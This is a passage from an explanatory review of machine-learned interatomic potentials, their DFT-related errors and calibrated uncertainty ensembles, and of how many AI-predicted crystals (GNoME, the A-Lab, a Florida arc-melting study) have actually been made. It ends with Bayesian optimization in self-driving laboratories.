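Some of the elastic error may come from the test. Mannan and colleagues deformed each crystal by at most 0.01%, so small leftover forces could easily distort the result. Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *MatCalc*, stretched crystals by 0.5 to 1% and got much better agreement with experiment. They tested ten newer potentials, with the same network designs trained on PBE and on r²SCAN, so they could separate the effect of the functional. Across eight properties of bulk solids, the potentials trained on r²SCAN had median errors of up to 7% of the measured values, compared with up to 22% for those trained on PBE. For thermal expansion, switching to r²SCAN reduced the typical overestimate from 19% to 6.9%. This is good evidence that DFT's own error now limits the accuracy of the best potentials on many properties of ordinary crystals.

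Inconsistent training data causes a different kind of error. Some large datasets include a correction to the DFT energies of certain metals only when oxygen or fluorine is present. Potentials trained on such data were off by 3 to 6 eV for oxygen-containing molecules sticking to metal surfaces, which is as much as the energy of a strong chemical bond. Potentials trained on uniform PBE data did not have this error.

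A newer functional doesn't improve every prediction. *Stable Machine Learning Potentials for Liquid Metals via Dataset Engineering* (2026) found no consistent advantage for either PBE or r²SCAN in predicting the density of liquid metals or how fast their atoms diffuse. The r²SCAN potential in *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) predicted most melting points very well, but it put gold's at about 830 K instead of the actual 1,338 K. Its developers attribute this error both to the functional, which makes gold too soft (a bulk modulus of 153.5 GPa, compared with 182 GPa in experiments), and to the network, which didn't fit its training data closely enough.

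AI can also work on the functional. In *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026), AI agents looked for improvements to r²SCAN. Their version cut the average error in the band gaps of 24 solids from 1.26 to 0.96 eV. (A solid's band gap determines how it conducts electricity and absorbs light.) A random search did nearly as well, at 1.02 eV, and an older but slower functional reaches 0.66 eV.

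### Moving ions, surfaces and nanowires

Universal potentials learn mostly from the interior of crystals, and they get less reliable as atoms move into less familiar surroundings.

In a battery, ions hop from site to site through a solid, and each hop has to cross an energy barrier. The ions' diffusivity D depends exponentially on that barrier E:

D = D₀ × exp(−E / kT)

Here D₀ is a constant of the material, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, changing the barrier by 0.06 eV changes the diffusivity tenfold. *Evaluation of Foundational Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Migration Barrier Predictions* (Bheemaguli, Xiao and Sai Gautam, 2025) tested five potentials on 574 hops and found average errors of 0.31 to 0.35 eV compared with DFT. An error of 0.31 eV changes the predicted diffusivity by a factor of more than 100,000. Without 17 extreme cases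 that all five potentials got badly wrong, the average errors were still 0.24 to 0.29 eV.

These potentials are still useful for screening. Two of them correctly separated good conductors from bad ones, using a 0.5 eV cutoff, more than 82% of the time. Two also gave a better first guess at the ion's path than the usual straight line in over 71% of structures, and a better guess can shorten the DFT calculation that follows.

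Zirconia, a ceramic, is a harder test. Researchers have watched two joined grains of it separate under an electron microscope, with the neck between them thinning into a wire a few atoms wide. In *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026) computed DFT energies and forces for each stage and tested 26 potentials against them. Errors were smallest in the bulk solid, and force errors were largest in the necks. Orb-v3 had the lowest overall errors, but the version they studied in more detail was off by 66% on average for the energy needed to create a surface, compared with 16% for a MACE model.

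The team then trained both models further on zirconia. This fine-tuning reduced the surface errors to 6% for Orb and 3% for MACE, although the new training data included some of the same or similar surfaces. But it worsened the previously good predictions of the bulk crystal's vibration frequencies. Orb's error rose from 0.5 to 3.1 terahertz, and MACE's doubled. Training on only one shape, such as wires, often made predictions for the other shapes worse, while a mixture of all five shapes gave more even results. Anyone who fine-tunes a potential for a new task should therefore repeat the old tests.

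### An ensemble calibrated on experiment

Researchers studying a new material usually have no measurements to compare with, so they want a realistic error bar from the potential. The usual method is to train several networks on the same DFT data and see how much their predictions differ. The differences can reveal errors in reproducing DFT but not errors in DFT itself, because every network learned from the same functional.

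Kellner and colleagues instead trained five potentials on different versions of DFT: PBE, two variants of PBE, r²SCAN, and r²SCAN with a term for van der Waals attraction. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the five, with weights that add up to 1. The team then chose the weights, and how much they should vary, using reference data that came largely from experiments. The data covered the atomization energies of 222 molecules and the cohesive energies, lattice constants and bulk moduli of 44 solids. Leaving aside some technical terms, the calibration makes this sum as small as possible:

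Σ (error² / σ²) + Σ log(σ²)

The error is the difference between the reference value and the central prediction, and σ is the ensemble's stated uncertainty for that prediction. The first term penalises errors that are large relative to σ. The second penalises large values of σ, so an ensemble can't avoid a penalty by reporting high uncertainty for every prediction.

The best weights turned out to be almost entirely r²SCAN with van der Waals attraction. Around this central potential, the team built four others, each with the weights shifted in a different direction that the data left uncertain. They call the whole ensemble PET-UAFD. Its uncertainty for any property is

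σ = √(sum of (shifted potential's prediction − central prediction)²)

For liquid gallium at 326 K, the central potential predicts a density of 6.012 g/cm³, and the others predict 6.212, 5.917, 6.014 and 6.043. The formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.22. The measured density is 6.08, well within that range.

Gallium was one of 21 liquids tested, mostly molten metals. The calibration had used no liquids, so the test could show whether the error bars carry over to new conditions. The table shows some of the results, with densities in g/cm³.

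| Liquid | Measured | Central prediction | Range of the other four | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, 326 K | 6.08 | 6.01 | 5.92–6.21 | 0.22 |
| Water | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.08–1.28 | 0.16 |
| Manganese | 5.97 | 5.24 | 4.52–6.86 | 1.78 |
| Chromium | 6.27 | 4.83 | 3.65–5.96 | 1.64 |
| Gallium arsenide | 5.71 | 4.96 | 4.96–5.20 | 0.24 |

The predictions for manganese and chromium are poor, but a user who had no measurement could have seen from the wide spread that they were unreliable. Across the 25 published combinations of liquid and temperature, the measured density lies within one stated uncertainty of the prediction in 12, where about 17 would be expected, and within two in 24. The stated uncertainties are therefore somewhat too small but still informative.

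Calibration did not make the predicted densities more accurate. The central potential and the best of the five original potentials both had an average error of 0.30 g/cm³. However, the ensemble adds a way to tell which predictions to trust.

The spread can also show what DFT gets wrong. Kellner and colleagues computed the distribution of distances between atoms in liquid gallium. The members' curves differed at most distances but all crossed at certain points, and the measured curve passed through the same points. The team concluded that the liquid contains two kinds of local arrangement, and that DFT mainly gets their proportions wrong.

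Used naively, the ensemble takes 25 times as much computation as one potential, because each of its five members needs its own simulation and each step of those simulations requires all five original potentials. A second version, PET-EXP, avoids almost all of the extra computation. Its five potentials share one network except for the final layers. PET-EXP runs a single simulation with the central potential, then reweights the stored snapshots to estimate what the other members would have given. For liquid gallium, this gave almost the same error bars as the full ensemble.

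### When every member is wrong

Gallium arsenide is the only case where the central prediction misses by more than twice the stated uncertainty. It misses by three times the uncertainty, which should happen about once in 500 predictions. All five members put the density 9 to 13% too low, and their predictions were fairly close to one another. The five original potentials also gave densities that were too low, so no moderate change in the weights would have brought the true value within the predicted range.

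This problem had already appeared in the calibration. Kellner and colleagues removed carbon and vanadium from the data because the members predicted similar bulk moduli for each element, but these were far from the measured values. Calcium's cohesive energy had the same problem. Removing such cases makes the fit more stable, but a small spread is most misleading there, so the calibrated uncertainties probably look better than they should.

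Potentials can share a mistake because they leave out the same physics or have the same training data or design. All five of the team's potentials started from one network trained on OMat24, and all ignore direct interactions between atoms more than 4.5 Å apart. As a result, solid noble gases do not hold together in any of them. Outside this ensemble, *MACE-POLAR-1* (2026) compared several potentials with the measured densities of 62 organic liquids, and all tended to predict densities that were too high.

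Liquid arsenic shows how one different potential can help an ensemble. Three of the five original potentials lack enough van der Waals attraction, and their simulated liquid expanded to less than a sixth of its real density. The other two stayed within 10% of the measured density, and the full ensemble gave a large uncertainty. An ensemble of only the first three would have wrongly predicted, with little uncertainty, that arsenic is not a liquid.

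Even when an ensemble's models disagree, a user has to decide how much disagreement is too much. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, trained an ensemble on two kinds of tungsten structure, gently stretched crystals and tiny spheres, then tested it on structures with defects. All of these were new to the ensemble, but it flagged only 0.076% of them. The team set the threshold for flagging using the training data, and because the spheres had been hard to learn, the threshold was too high. Another method, which checks how unusual the structure itself is, flagged 75%.

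Sometimes the measurement is at fault. Two published densities for liquid vanadium differ by 0.2 g/cm³, more than the ensemble's stated uncertainty of 0.13. For grey tin, one experimental value of the bulk modulus was 111 GPa, while a DFT calculation gave 45.6. *Lattice dynamics and structural phase stability of group-IV elemental solids* (2026) recommends 42.5 GPa because separate measurements of tin's elastic constants give a value close to the DFT result.

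## Predicted crystals: how many can be made?

Researchers use computed energies to predict which crystals should exist. Public databases now list hundreds of thousands of compounds that appear stable in calculations but that nobody has made. Chemists have tried to make only a small fraction of them. Their reported success rates range from none of 15 to 15 of 16, depending largely on which compounds they chose and what they counted as a success.

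### The convex hull

A compound can have a low energy and still be unstable, because its atoms might reach a lower energy by separating into other substances. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy of −400 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, relative to the pure elements. A₃B could separate into AB and pure A, with half of the atoms in each, and this mixture would have an energy of −200 meV per atom. If the calculated energy of A₃B is −230 meV per atom, it should be stable, because its energy is 30 meV below the mixture's. If it is −180 meV, A₃B should decompose.

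The convex hull is the lower boundary of these energies plotted against composition. It consists of straight lines (or flat faces, for three or more elements) that join the stable compounds. A compound on the hull can't lower its energy by separating into others. The hulls in the databases are based on DFT energies, which are calculated at absolute zero for crystals in which every site holds one particular element.

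A hull's accuracy depends on the list of compounds used to build it. Suppose somebody now discovers A₂B, with an energy of −350 meV. A₃B could separate into A₂B and pure A, which together have an energy of about −262 meV. A₃B's own energy is still −230 meV, so it is now 32 meV above the hull. Compounds in poorly explored chemical systems therefore tend to look more stable than they are.

### GNoME's list

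The Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) and Alexandria each list around 100,000 compounds as stable. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects structures reported from experiments, has about 200,000 entries, some of them duplicates.

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced a much longer list from its GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) project. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team generated more than a billion candidates, mainly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's stability. The team then used DFT to calculate the energies of the most promising ones and retrained the network on the results. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. The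 search found 2.2 million structures below the existing hull, but many of these competed with one another, which left 381,000 new entries on the updated hull. A later version of the list also includes compounds up to 1 meV above the hull and has 554,054 entries, according to *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025).

The 80% measures agreement with DFT, not with experiment. Other researchers had independently made crystals that matched 736 of DeepMind's structures. This shows that the method can find real compounds, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other entries chemists had tried and failed to make. DeepMind also recalculated some energies with the newer functional r²SCAN, and 84% of the new compounds of two or three elements remained stable.

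Most of the list's novelty lies in its combinations of elements. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 publicly released GNoME entries. About 77% had a familiar ratio of atoms, such as one to one to three, but only 3.6% used a set of elements found in any experimental formula reported since 1980. The sample may not represent the whole list, because DeepMind did not fully explain how it chose those entries.

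### How the A-Lab made its targets

On the day DeepMind published GNoME, a group at Berkeley reported results from the A-Lab, a laboratory in which robots make inorganic powders and software interprets the results, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The group started with compounds that the Materials Project database marked as "theoretical" and placed within 10 meV of the hull, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. It then removed compounds with rare, toxic or radioactive elements and any composition listed in a standard handbook or in recipes extracted from 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air. The group chose the ones whose ingredients it could easily get.

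For each target, software proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones. Szymanski and colleagues give the example of MgNi(PO₃)₄, whose first recipe used the most common sources of magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. For the second, the software found a similar known compound, BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, and replaced its barium ingredient with nickel oxide. Another model suggested a temperature for each recipe, and the laboratory used the average, 900 °C. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target, an algorithm chose further recipes. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, and 30% produced their target.

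The X-ray measurement is called powder diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the distances between its layers of atoms, so the measured pattern is a row of peaks. The peaks' angles show the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and the peaks' heights depend on which elements are where in that unit.

The A-Lab's software needed a pattern simulated from the DFT structure to recognise a compound that had no measured pattern. DFT had overestimated the volume of known crystals' repeating units by about 4%, which shifts the peaks, so the team trained neural networks to correct the size. This cut the average error to 1.8%. Another neural network learned to identify compounds from simulated patterns, with 200 variations for each one to imitate strain, impurities and other flaws in real samples. Finally, a program adjusted the details of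 the proposed structures until their calculated pattern matched the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. Its developers had trained the program on only eight patterns of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on only three mixtures of two other compounds, but it would be used on dozens of unfamiliar materials.

### New to whom?

The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Staff made two more by hand, bringing the total to 43. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes.

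| Problem | Number of the 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| Structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem concerns order. In an ordered crystal each element has its own sites, while in a disordered one two or more elements share the same kind of site at random. In one clear case, Mg₃NiO₄, the Materials Project predicted a crystal with separate sites for magnesium and nickel, which would produce an extra diffraction peak near 21 degrees. The A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. The size of the repeating unit also pointed to a random mixture. It is 4.214 Å for magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å for nickel oxide and 4.203 Å for the sample, about a quarter of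 the way from the first to the second. This is the size expected for an ordinary blend with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, and chemists have studied such blends for years.

Five other products were probably disordered compounds known since the 1980s, all related to the pigment Naples yellow. For a compound of magnesium, vanadium and copper, the peak that would have revealed the predicted order lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10.

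Leeman and colleagues had to extract the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. X-rays also can't always distinguish ordered and disordered versions of a material. Tin and antimony, for example, scatter X-rays almost equally because they have nearly the same number of electrons, so swapping their positions barely changes the measurements. The critics argue that anyone who claims a new material must show that it explains the data better than known materials do.

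Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, automatically compared the geometry of the crystals and found a close match in the ICSD for all 43. Some of the matched pairs differ by an element, so a close match isn't always the same compound.

*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, January 2026) changed the result to 36 of 57 targets made. The team had refitted the X-ray data by hand and judged four reported successes inconclusive. It also dropped one target that the software had seen in training. The team acknowledged that readers could misinterpret its claims of novelty, and explained that the compounds were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The corrected paper counts a target as made if either an ordered or a partly disordered version forms.

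| Rule for counting a success | A-Lab result |
|---|---|
| Original paper: target found by the A-Lab's software | 41 of 58 |
| Correction: ordered or partly disordered version of a target new to the software | 36 of 57 |
| Leeman and colleagues: predicted compound formed, even if already known | 3 of 58 |
| Leeman and colleagues: predicted compound formed and never reported before | 0 of 58 |

The two sides still disagree about some of the X-ray patterns. The A-Lab team had the original data, and outside reviewers checked its new fits, so its claim to have made roughly the right structure in 36 cases is fairly credible. The critics were right about novelty, and the correction largely leaves their objection about atomic order unanswered, because it counts disordered products as successes. The 36 successes are good evidence that the A-Lab can make a compound without having seen a recipe for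 it, but weak evidence that the databases can predict new materials. The databases give the energy of the ordered crystal, which in many cases probably did not form.

### Thirty-four predictions in an arc furnace

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, a physics group at the University of Florida, tested database predictions more strictly in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that OQMD, the Materials Project or Alexandria listed on or near the hull. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

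They used arc melting, in which an electric arc melts pieces of the elements together within seconds, and melted each sample three to five times. The method is quick and cheap, but the melt cools so quickly that atoms can freeze in a disordered arrangement. The team therefore reheated eight of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

Their software compared each X-ray pattern with known compounds, the predicted structures and disordered versions of those structures. This comparison addresses the main weakness Leeman and colleagues had found. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped write the code and ran fits when instructed, and the researchers chose the final structure for every sample.

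| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The lowest-energy structure predicted by at least one database | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered alloy | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds or elements | 11 |
| Nothing that the team could identify | 4 |

Three of the 34 met the strict standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight after reheating. YCoSi₃ formed a previously unreported ordered structure, but it wasn't the predicted one, and a 1974 study had already listed the composition. YAl₃Cu₂ was borderline. Its aluminium and copper atoms mostly took their predicted sites, but chemists already knew the same type of structure from a slightly different mix of the three elements.

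The other three ordered compounds were already known, but the databases had not flagged them as known, and the team found the papers only in a later search. The Materials Project labelled one of them, YSnCu, "theoretical" although it was in the ICSD.

The number of disordered products is slightly uncertain. Two of the ten contain iron and cobalt, which are neighbours in the periodic table. If those elements were ordered, the extra X-ray peaks would be at most 0.04% as high as the strongest peak, far too small to detect. A third compound, of aluminium, manganese and gold, was also ambiguous, so all three could be the predicted crystals.

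When a sample splits into other compounds, the cause may be an incomplete hull, wrong energies, or the heating and cooling. Wrong energies are certainly part of the explanation. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are below the hull in one and above it in another. Ti₂Pt₈Ge, for example, is 4 meV below the hull in OQMD and 103 meV above it in Alexandria. The predicted structure of GdPt₂Ge also differs between the two databases, and the sample matched the one in Alexandria. The A-Lab had run into a similar problem when it tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ and got LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that is 120 meV above the hull in DFT calculations.

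A failed attempt doesn't prove that a compound can't exist. The A-Lab's staff made one target only after heating it to a higher temperature than the software had chosen, and some of the Florida targets might form by a slower method than arc melting.

### Why elements mix

About half of the entries in the ICSD have some disorder, so the ten disordered products are not surprising. The main reason is entropy, which the hull leaves out because it is drawn for absolute zero. At higher temperatures, the stable form of a material is the one with the lowest free energy:

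free energy = energy − temperature × entropy

Entropy depends on the number of ways to arrange the atoms. Suppose a crystal has N sites that two elements share equally. If the atoms can sit anywhere, there are roughly 2^N arrangements, compared with only one for a perfectly ordered crystal. The entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the logarithm of that number:

entropy = k × ln(2^N) = N × k × ln 2

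Each mixed site therefore adds k ln 2. At 1,000 °C, which is 1,273 K, this lowers the free energy by

1,273 K × 0.0862 meV/K × 0.693 = 76 meV per mixed site

If half of the crystal's atoms are on mixed sites, the gain is 38 meV per atom. In OQMD, only three of the 34 Florida targets have a stability margin larger than that, and all three formed ordered compounds. The ten targets that came out disordered all had margins of about 25 meV or less.

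The margin is only a rough guide, because it compares the ordered crystal with a mixture of other compounds. Whether the crystal is ordered or disordered depends on the energy needed to scramble its own atoms. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) calculated this energy by letting similar elements swap places. It was typically 36 meV per atom in ten experimentally known crystals and 0.1 meV in 23 GNoME crystals. If half of the atoms can mix, entropy outweighs 36 meV only above roughly 930 °C, but it outweighs 0.1 meV at about −270 °C. The energy was low enough for the elements to mix below 27 °C in 18 of the 23 GNoME crystals and in none of the experimental ones. However, the 23 are not typical of the whole GNoME list, because a test for implausible structures had already flagged them.

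The 76 meV figure is an upper limit for two elements, because real atoms rarely mix completely at random. But disorder can also persist at temperatures where the ordered crystal is more stable, because atoms in a cool solid move so slowly that they may never reach their sites in the ordered crystal. One of the Florida samples, Hf₂MoIr, still lacked the predicted order of molybdenum and iridium after a week at 1,000 °C. If that order is stable only well below this temperature, heating the sample for longer won't produce it, and at lower temperatures the ordering could take impractically long.

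Disorder also affects AI systems that propose crystals directly. The generative model MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆, and the compound's disordered form was then reported as a success. But Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had made this form in 1971.

An earlier Florida experiment with generated crystals was even less successful. In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate 200,000 structures, narrowed them down to 773 likely superconductors and arc-melted 18. Only two of the 18 were on the hull, and both formed disordered alloys. The team took X-ray patterns of eleven samples in all, and none had the predicted structure. Yet nine of the 18 became superconducting above 4.2 K, probably because they contained disordered alloys or simple compounds, most of which were already known to superconduct. Someone who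 measured only superconductivity might have concluded that half the predictions were correct.

Prakash and colleagues suspect that their model was finding gaps in the databases. Nearly two thirds of the pairs of elements involved have no known ordered compound, so the hull contained few competing compounds.

### From 0 of 15 to 15 of 16

Di Gianluca and colleagues compare their result with several earlier tests. In 2015, Gautier's group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all with the predicted ordered structure and previously unreported compositions. A year later, Narayan's group tried 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, report making 7 of 16 oxides.

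| Test | Successes | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier, 2015 | 15 of 16 | Predicted ordered structure, not reported before |
| Narayan, 2016 | 0 of 15 | No target formed |
| A-Lab, corrected 2026 | 36 of 57 | Ordered or partly disordered, may be known |
| Prein and colleagues, 2025 | 7 of 16 | Target structure present in the sample, may be known |
| Florida, 2026 | 3 of 34 | Predicted ordered structure, not reported before |

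Much of the gap between the A-Lab's 63% and Florida's 9% comes from how each team counted successes. If the Florida team had also accepted disordered versions and known compounds, it would have had about 16 successes out of 34, or 47%. If Leeman and colleagues are right, the A-Lab would have had no successes under Florida's stricter rule.

The result from Prein and colleagues is also smaller than it first appears. Six of their seven compounds had already been reported in some form. The target form of the seventh, Y₂MnFeO₆, made up 3.3% of the sample, and the rest included two known forms with the same composition. The team had started with 24 targets, but eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be measured.

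Counting rules can't explain why Gautier's group did so much better than Narayan's. Both groups calculated their own hulls for each chemical system instead of relying on a database. But Gautier's group stayed within one well-understood family, compounds of three elements in equal parts with 18 outer electrons, and chose targets with large margins. Its six purest products were at least 130 meV below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the ordered compounds in the Florida study and well beyond what mixing half of the atoms could offset at 1,000 °C. Narayan's group looked for compounds in systems where nobody had ever found one with all three elements, often because none forms, though sometimes because nobody has looked.

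The Florida study shows the same pattern, because its targets came from three lists.

| How the team chose the targets | Formed an ordered compound | Of these, already known |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with no known three-element compound | 0 of 10 | – |
| Systems with exactly one known three-element compound | 3 of 16 | 0 |
| Compounds with low predicted disorder | 5 of 8 | 3 |

The numbers are small, but they suggest a trade-off between success rate and novelty. The list with the highest success rate mostly produced known compounds, while all three compounds that met the strict standard came from the middle list. A team that wants a high success rate can stay close to known chemistry, but it will find fewer new compounds.

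### Which filters help

The most useful filter in the Florida study was a neural network that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. It gave 14 of the targets a probability above 50%. None of those formed an ordered compound, and nine formed disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

A second filter checks whether a structure holds together when its atoms are slightly displaced. If a small push would send the atoms towards a different arrangement, the structure is unlikely to exist, even if its energy is low. The team ran this check with MatterSim, a machine-learned potential of the kind described in the previous section. For eight targets, every structure below the hull failed the check, and none of these targets formed. For YCoSi₃, the check also favoured the structure that formed over the predicted one.

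Eleven of the 34 targets had a predicted disorder below 20%, were below the OQMD hull and passed the displacement check. Eight of these formed an ordered compound, and none of the other 23 did. This separation is impressive, but the team worked out this combination of criteria after seeing the results, and ZrPt₅Si was right at the 20% cutoff. Three of the eight were known compounds, which may have been in the disorder model's training data. A fair test would apply the same three criteria to new targets chosen in advance.

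Other groups train models to predict whether chemists can make a compound. Prein and colleagues used about 49,000 compositions with a known synthesis and 129,000 marked as theoretical. One network ranks compounds by formula and another by crystal structure, and the score combines the two rankings. Among compositions held out of training, 76% of the model's selections had been made, compared with 53% for a simple rule that accepts anything within 50 meV of the hull. Both methods found about 80% of the compounds that had been made. Combining the networks matters, because in an earlier trial the formula network alone picked nine candidates and none of them formed.

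A model like this learns to recognise compounds that resemble those already made. When a database wrongly marks a known compound as theoretical, a good model will score it highly and place it near the top of a list of supposedly new candidates. That probably explains why so many of the team's successes were already known. Better records and stricter tests of novelty would help more here than a better network. One common method of comparison reveals little about what is new, because nearly every crystal passes. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) found that with this method, at least 97.9% of the crystals in every set it checked had no match in the Materials Project.

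Synthesis scores can also miss disorder, in which different elements share the same sites in a crystal. The model in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* rated tens of thousands of GNoME's four-element compounds as possible to make, but it can't account for disorder. Of those compounds, 81% contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have actually made. Similar metals often share sites, so many of these candidates may form only as disordered alloys.

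*AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) estimates that 80 to 84% of GNoME's compounds would be disordered. Part of the reason is that GNoME contains many compounds of four or five elements, but even among three-element compounds the estimate is 59 to 65% for GNoME and 35 to 39% for Alexandria. If the overall estimate holds for the 381,000 entries on GNoME's original hull, roughly 60,000 to 75,000 would be ordered. Some of those would still decompose or prove too hard to make, as the Florida mixtures did, leaving a lot of new materials but far fewer than the 381,000 listed. The estimate comes from a model trained on known compounds, so a laboratory test of a few hundred randomly chosen entries would be a much better guide.

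## Laboratories where AI chooses the experiments

Researchers chose the 34 compounds that the Florida group melted, and after each failure they had to decide whether to try again. In a self-driving laboratory, software makes these decisions. It proposes a recipe, robots make the sample, instruments measure it, and the software updates its model with the result before proposing the next recipe. The A-Lab at Berkeley works this way. Calculations can guide the proposals, but every round ends with a physical measurement, so an error in the calculations may result in only a few failed samples.

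### Choosing a furnace temperature

Bayesian optimization is the standard way to choose the next trial. It combines a statistical model, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting, with a rule that uses both to choose which setting to try next.

Suppose a chemist wants the furnace temperature that gives the purest product. She can set it from 600 to 1,000 °C in steps of 50. Before any trial, her model expects 50% purity at every temperature, give or take 20 points. It also assumes that similar temperatures give similar results:

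similarity = exp(−(temperature difference)² / (2 × 100²))

Two temperatures 50 °C apart have a similarity of 0.88, and two that are 200 °C apart have 0.14. A trial therefore reveals a lot about nearby temperatures and little about distant ones. For an untested temperature, the model gives

estimate = 50 + kᵀK⁻¹(y − 50)

uncertainty = 20 × √(1 − kᵀK⁻¹k)

Here k lists the similarities between the new temperature and the tested ones, K contains the similarities among the tested ones, and y lists the measured purities. The chemist then gives each temperature a score:

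score = estimate + 2 × uncertainty

A score can be high because the estimate is promising or because little is known. A number smaller than 2 would keep her closer to the best result so far, and a larger one would make her explore more.

She starts with trials at 700 °C, which gives 30% purity, and 900 °C, which gives 60%. The table shows the scores after each further trial, with measured purities in bold.

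| Temperature (°C) | After 2 trials | After 3 trials | After 4 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 69 | 67 | 55 |
| 650 | 50 | 48 | 36 |
| 700 | **30** | **30** | **30** |
| 750 | 52 | 56 | 64 |
| 800 | 68 | 76 | 84 |
| 850 | 71 | 78 | **80** |
| 900 | **60** | **60** | **60** |
| 950 | 79 | 50 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 89 | **25** | **25** |

After two trials, 950 °C has the highest estimate, but 1,000 °C has the highest score because the estimate there is much less certain. She tries 1,000 °C and gets only 25%. The highest score is now at 850 °C, so she tries it and gets 80%. Her fifth trial, at 800 °C, gives 70%. After that, no untested temperature scores above about 70, so she stops.

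She has used five trials, while a full grid takes nine. The saving is modest because she is varying only one setting. Someone who tried the nine temperatures in random order would reach 850 °C on the fifth trial on average, without knowing that it was the best. She reached it on the fourth. Four settings with nine values each give 6,561 combinations, which makes a full grid impractical, and a good model can then save far more trials.

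The savings depend on the assumption that similar conditions give similar results. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The films crystallized well only between 650 and 690 °C, just above an abrupt threshold. A model based on the assumption that results change smoothly over 100 °C could easily miss such a narrow range.

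### How large are the savings?

The best-known figures mostly measure time or money. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *First-ever autonomous material synthesis by pulsed laser deposition* reports a 10- to 100-fold speedup in exploring tungsten diselenide films. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It also describes a project in which robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, directed by an OpenAI agent, made proteins without living cells.

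| Laboratory | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 10 to 100 times faster | Traditional growth, one sample after another |
| A-Lab | About 100 times faster | A human researcher |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | 40% lower production cost | A published benchmark |

None of these figures compares the number of experiments with the number a random search, a grid search or a human expert would have needed. A faster laboratory may run as many experiments as before, or more. The OpenAI agent needed over 36,000 different reactions to get its result.

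The agents of Takahara and colleagues needed only 18 experiments, but even that may not be fewer than a simple grid would have needed. If temperature had been the only setting, a grid with steps of 40 °C would have covered a 400 °C range in 11 trials and put at least one inside the window. Reducing the number of experiments wasn't the project's main aim, though. The agents wrote their own programs to analyze X-ray data and microscope images, and kept revising an explanation of how temperature affects the crystals. Such an explanation can be useful for the next material, where the best setting for the previous one often doesn't help.

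In a fair test, Bayesian optimization, a random search and an experienced chemist would start with the same material, equipment and information, and researchers would count the trials each needs to reach a set quality. They would have to repeat the test several times, because any of the three can do well by chance.

A laboratory can also save time by cutting trials short. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an older battery project that searched among 224 fast-charging schedules in 16 days. The researchers used Bayesian optimization. They also predicted each battery's lifetime from its first charging cycles instead of waiting for every battery to wear out. They then validated the result.

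Existing knowledge can also replace some trials. In *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026), a language model extracts synthesis conditions from the literature to suggest a starting point, and Bayesian optimization refines it. If our chemist had found 850 °C in a paper and started there, she would have gotten her best result in the first trial.

### The first-try result at Duke

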